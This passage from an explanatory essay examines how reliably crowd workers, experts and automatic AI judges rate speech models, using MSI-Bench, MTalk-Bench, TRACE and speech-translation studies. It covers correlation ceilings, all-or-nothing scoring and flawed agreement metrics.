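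This procedure may well produce better labels, but it is a weak test of whether experts and crowd workers agree. Corrections can understate the disagreement, because a reviewer who would have given a 3 may let a 4 stand. A reviewer whose job is to find mistakes may also change ratings that were within the normal range of opinion. Knowing which speaker is the machine would bias a reviewer too, because it is easy to hear stiffness in a voice one knows to be synthetic. Measuring agreement requires experts to rate the same conversations from scratch, without seeing the crowd's scores or the true answers.

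In the game, players who said they were the most familiar with AI identified the speaker correctly 78.8% of the time, compared with 64.2% for the least familiar and 50% for guessing. Education and gender made little difference, so Li and colleagues infer that experience matters more than demographics. The players chose to take part, and the most familiar may also have been the most motivated, so the gap could partly reflect effort. Still, it is a gap of almost 15 points among people whom most studies would all label naive listeners. Two crowds recruited a year apart could differ by several points because the public has become used to synthetic voices.

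### Reducing what the rater has to hear

Some designers avoid disagreement between crowd workers and experts by writing criteria that have a right answer. *MSI-Bench* (Xiong, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tests voice assistants in conversations among several people. In one scene, a parent quietly asks the assistant to order a birthday present and keep it secret from their daughter, who later asks what the parcel is. Whether the reply reveals the secret is a matter of fact, so a crowd worker and a linguist should give the same answer if both are paying attention. An attention check would improve such ratings more than a hearing test would.

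In MSI-Bench, a language model scores transcripts with the acoustic markup removed. Agreement between this model and human raters would therefore be evidence of how well it judges text, but not tone of voice. The benchmark's headline measure is the share of cases in which a reply meets every criterion. In English, the best system met 78.0% of the individual criteria but passed only 66.8% of the cases. All-or-nothing scoring magnifies rater errors. If a rater judges each criterion correctly 95% of the time and a case has five criteria, a flawless reply would pass only 77% of the time ($0.95^5$). Two groups with slightly different error rates could report quite different pass rates for the same model.

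Speech-to-speech translation puts heavier demands on listeners. Only someone who knows both languages can compare the meaning of the translation with the original, while anyone who speaks the target language can judge whether it sounds natural. Which judgement matters more depends on the use. In *Benchmarking Speech-to-Speech Translation Models*, Koudounas, Futami and colleagues (2026) treat accuracy as critical in medical conversations, and naturalness and lip-syncing as critical in video dubbing. A panel of bilingual clinicians and a panel of film fans could therefore rank the same system differently and both be right. The researchers collected human judgements for dubbing, podcasts and medical speech, and found that software that predicts a MOS could not predict which translations listeners preferred. In some cases, its scores correlated negatively with how well the translation preserved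 emotion.

### When an automatic judge "matches humans"

Developers increasingly replace human raters with AI models that listen to a speech model's replies or read descriptions of them, and they justify this by showing that the AI's ratings agree with people's. How much agreement is enough depends on how well people agree with each other. If an AI rater's scores correlate with people's at 0.5, that is good when two groups of people also correlate at only 0.5, but poor when they correlate at 0.95.

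The two groups in MTalk-Bench allow a rough estimate of how closely a perfect judge's scores could correlate with the ratings of both groups together. The students' and workers' ratings, including their ratings of the human speakers, correlate at 0.66 for semantic, 0.50 for paralinguistic and 0.74 for ambient judgements. If the groups are treated as two equal halves of one panel, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the combined panel reliabilities of 0.80, 0.67 and 0.85. The square root of each reliability is the highest correlation a perfect judge could be expected to reach.

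| Dimension | Ceiling for a perfect judge | Best audio judge tested |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Paralinguistic | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| Ambient | 0.92 | 0.48 |

The last column gives the highest correlation with the human arena ranking among the three AI judges that listened to the audio. The comparison is approximate because the judges' correlations may cover a slightly different set of models. A paralinguistic correlation of 0.70 is fairly close to the highest that the human data allow, though it looks mediocre on its own. The judges' main weakness is ambient sound, where the two human groups agreed quite well but two of the three judges had correlations of 0.10 or less.

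A badly chosen yardstick can also make a good judge look unreliable. Du and colleagues calculate a "pseudo agreement" between human and AI judges from their win rates. If $p_H$ is the share of comparisons in which people prefer model X to model Y and $p_L$ is the AI judge's share, the score is

$$p_H\,p_L + (1-p_H)(1-p_L)$$

The formula gives how often two judges would agree if they decided independently. Suppose that people prefer X 60% of the time and the AI judge always makes the same choice as they do. The formula gives $0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52$, barely above the 50% expected from coin tosses, although the true agreement is 100%. A judge that copied people perfectly would exceed the paper's threshold of 0.75 only for pairs in which one model won more than about 85% of the time. Du and colleagues found that few pairs exceeded the threshold and warned against relying on AI judges. The warning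 may be sound, but the models were so closely matched that few pairs would have exceeded the threshold whatever the judges chose.

The opposite error appears in the evaluation of TRACE, the automatic judge that Chandra and colleagues propose. TRACE converts each reply into a transcript and measurements such as pitch, loudness, speaking rate and estimated emotion, and a language model judges the reply from this text. On SpeakBench, TRACE matched the human overall labels 68.6% of the time, while the two human raters matched each other only 60% of the time, so TRACE seems to agree with people more often than people agree with each other.

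TRACE's higher agreement does not make it a better listener than a second person. The 60% figure for humans comes from a small subset and has a wide margin of error, so the true figure could be above 68.6%. The researchers also wrote the rule that combines TRACE's three judgements to reflect their understanding of each collection's purpose, with content taking priority on SpeakBench. A second human rater who weighted the dimensions differently would disagree with the labels for a legitimate reason. A judge can also exceed the agreement between two people just because its answers vary less at random than either person's.

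The usual baseline for such comparisons is random guessing, which gets 25% with four labels. Always giving the most common label is a harder baseline to beat. On S2S-Arena, raters labelled 58% of pairs "both bad" overall, so always answering "both bad" would score 58%, while TRACE scored 57%. For paralinguistics on SpeakBench, the constant answer would score 77%, while TRACE scored 39.6%. Human raters beat the constant answer by 17 points on S2S-Arena and by 5 on SpeakBench paralinguistics. TRACE finds some of the real winners that a constant answer would miss, which raw accuracy does not reflect, so kappa would be a fairer measure for both TRACE and the human raters.

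Koudounas and colleagues report that the best automatic measures for each use of speech translation correlate with human judgement at 0.90 or more. Correlations this high are easiest to reach when the systems differ widely in quality and the human scores average over many ratings. Under the same conditions, a second panel of listeners might match the human scores equally well or better. A measure's rankings can also depend on whose judgement it reproduces. In the arena results from MTalk-Bench, a judge that perfectly reproduced the students' preferences would rank human speakers third, while one that perfectly reproduced the MTurk workers' preferences would rank them eighth.
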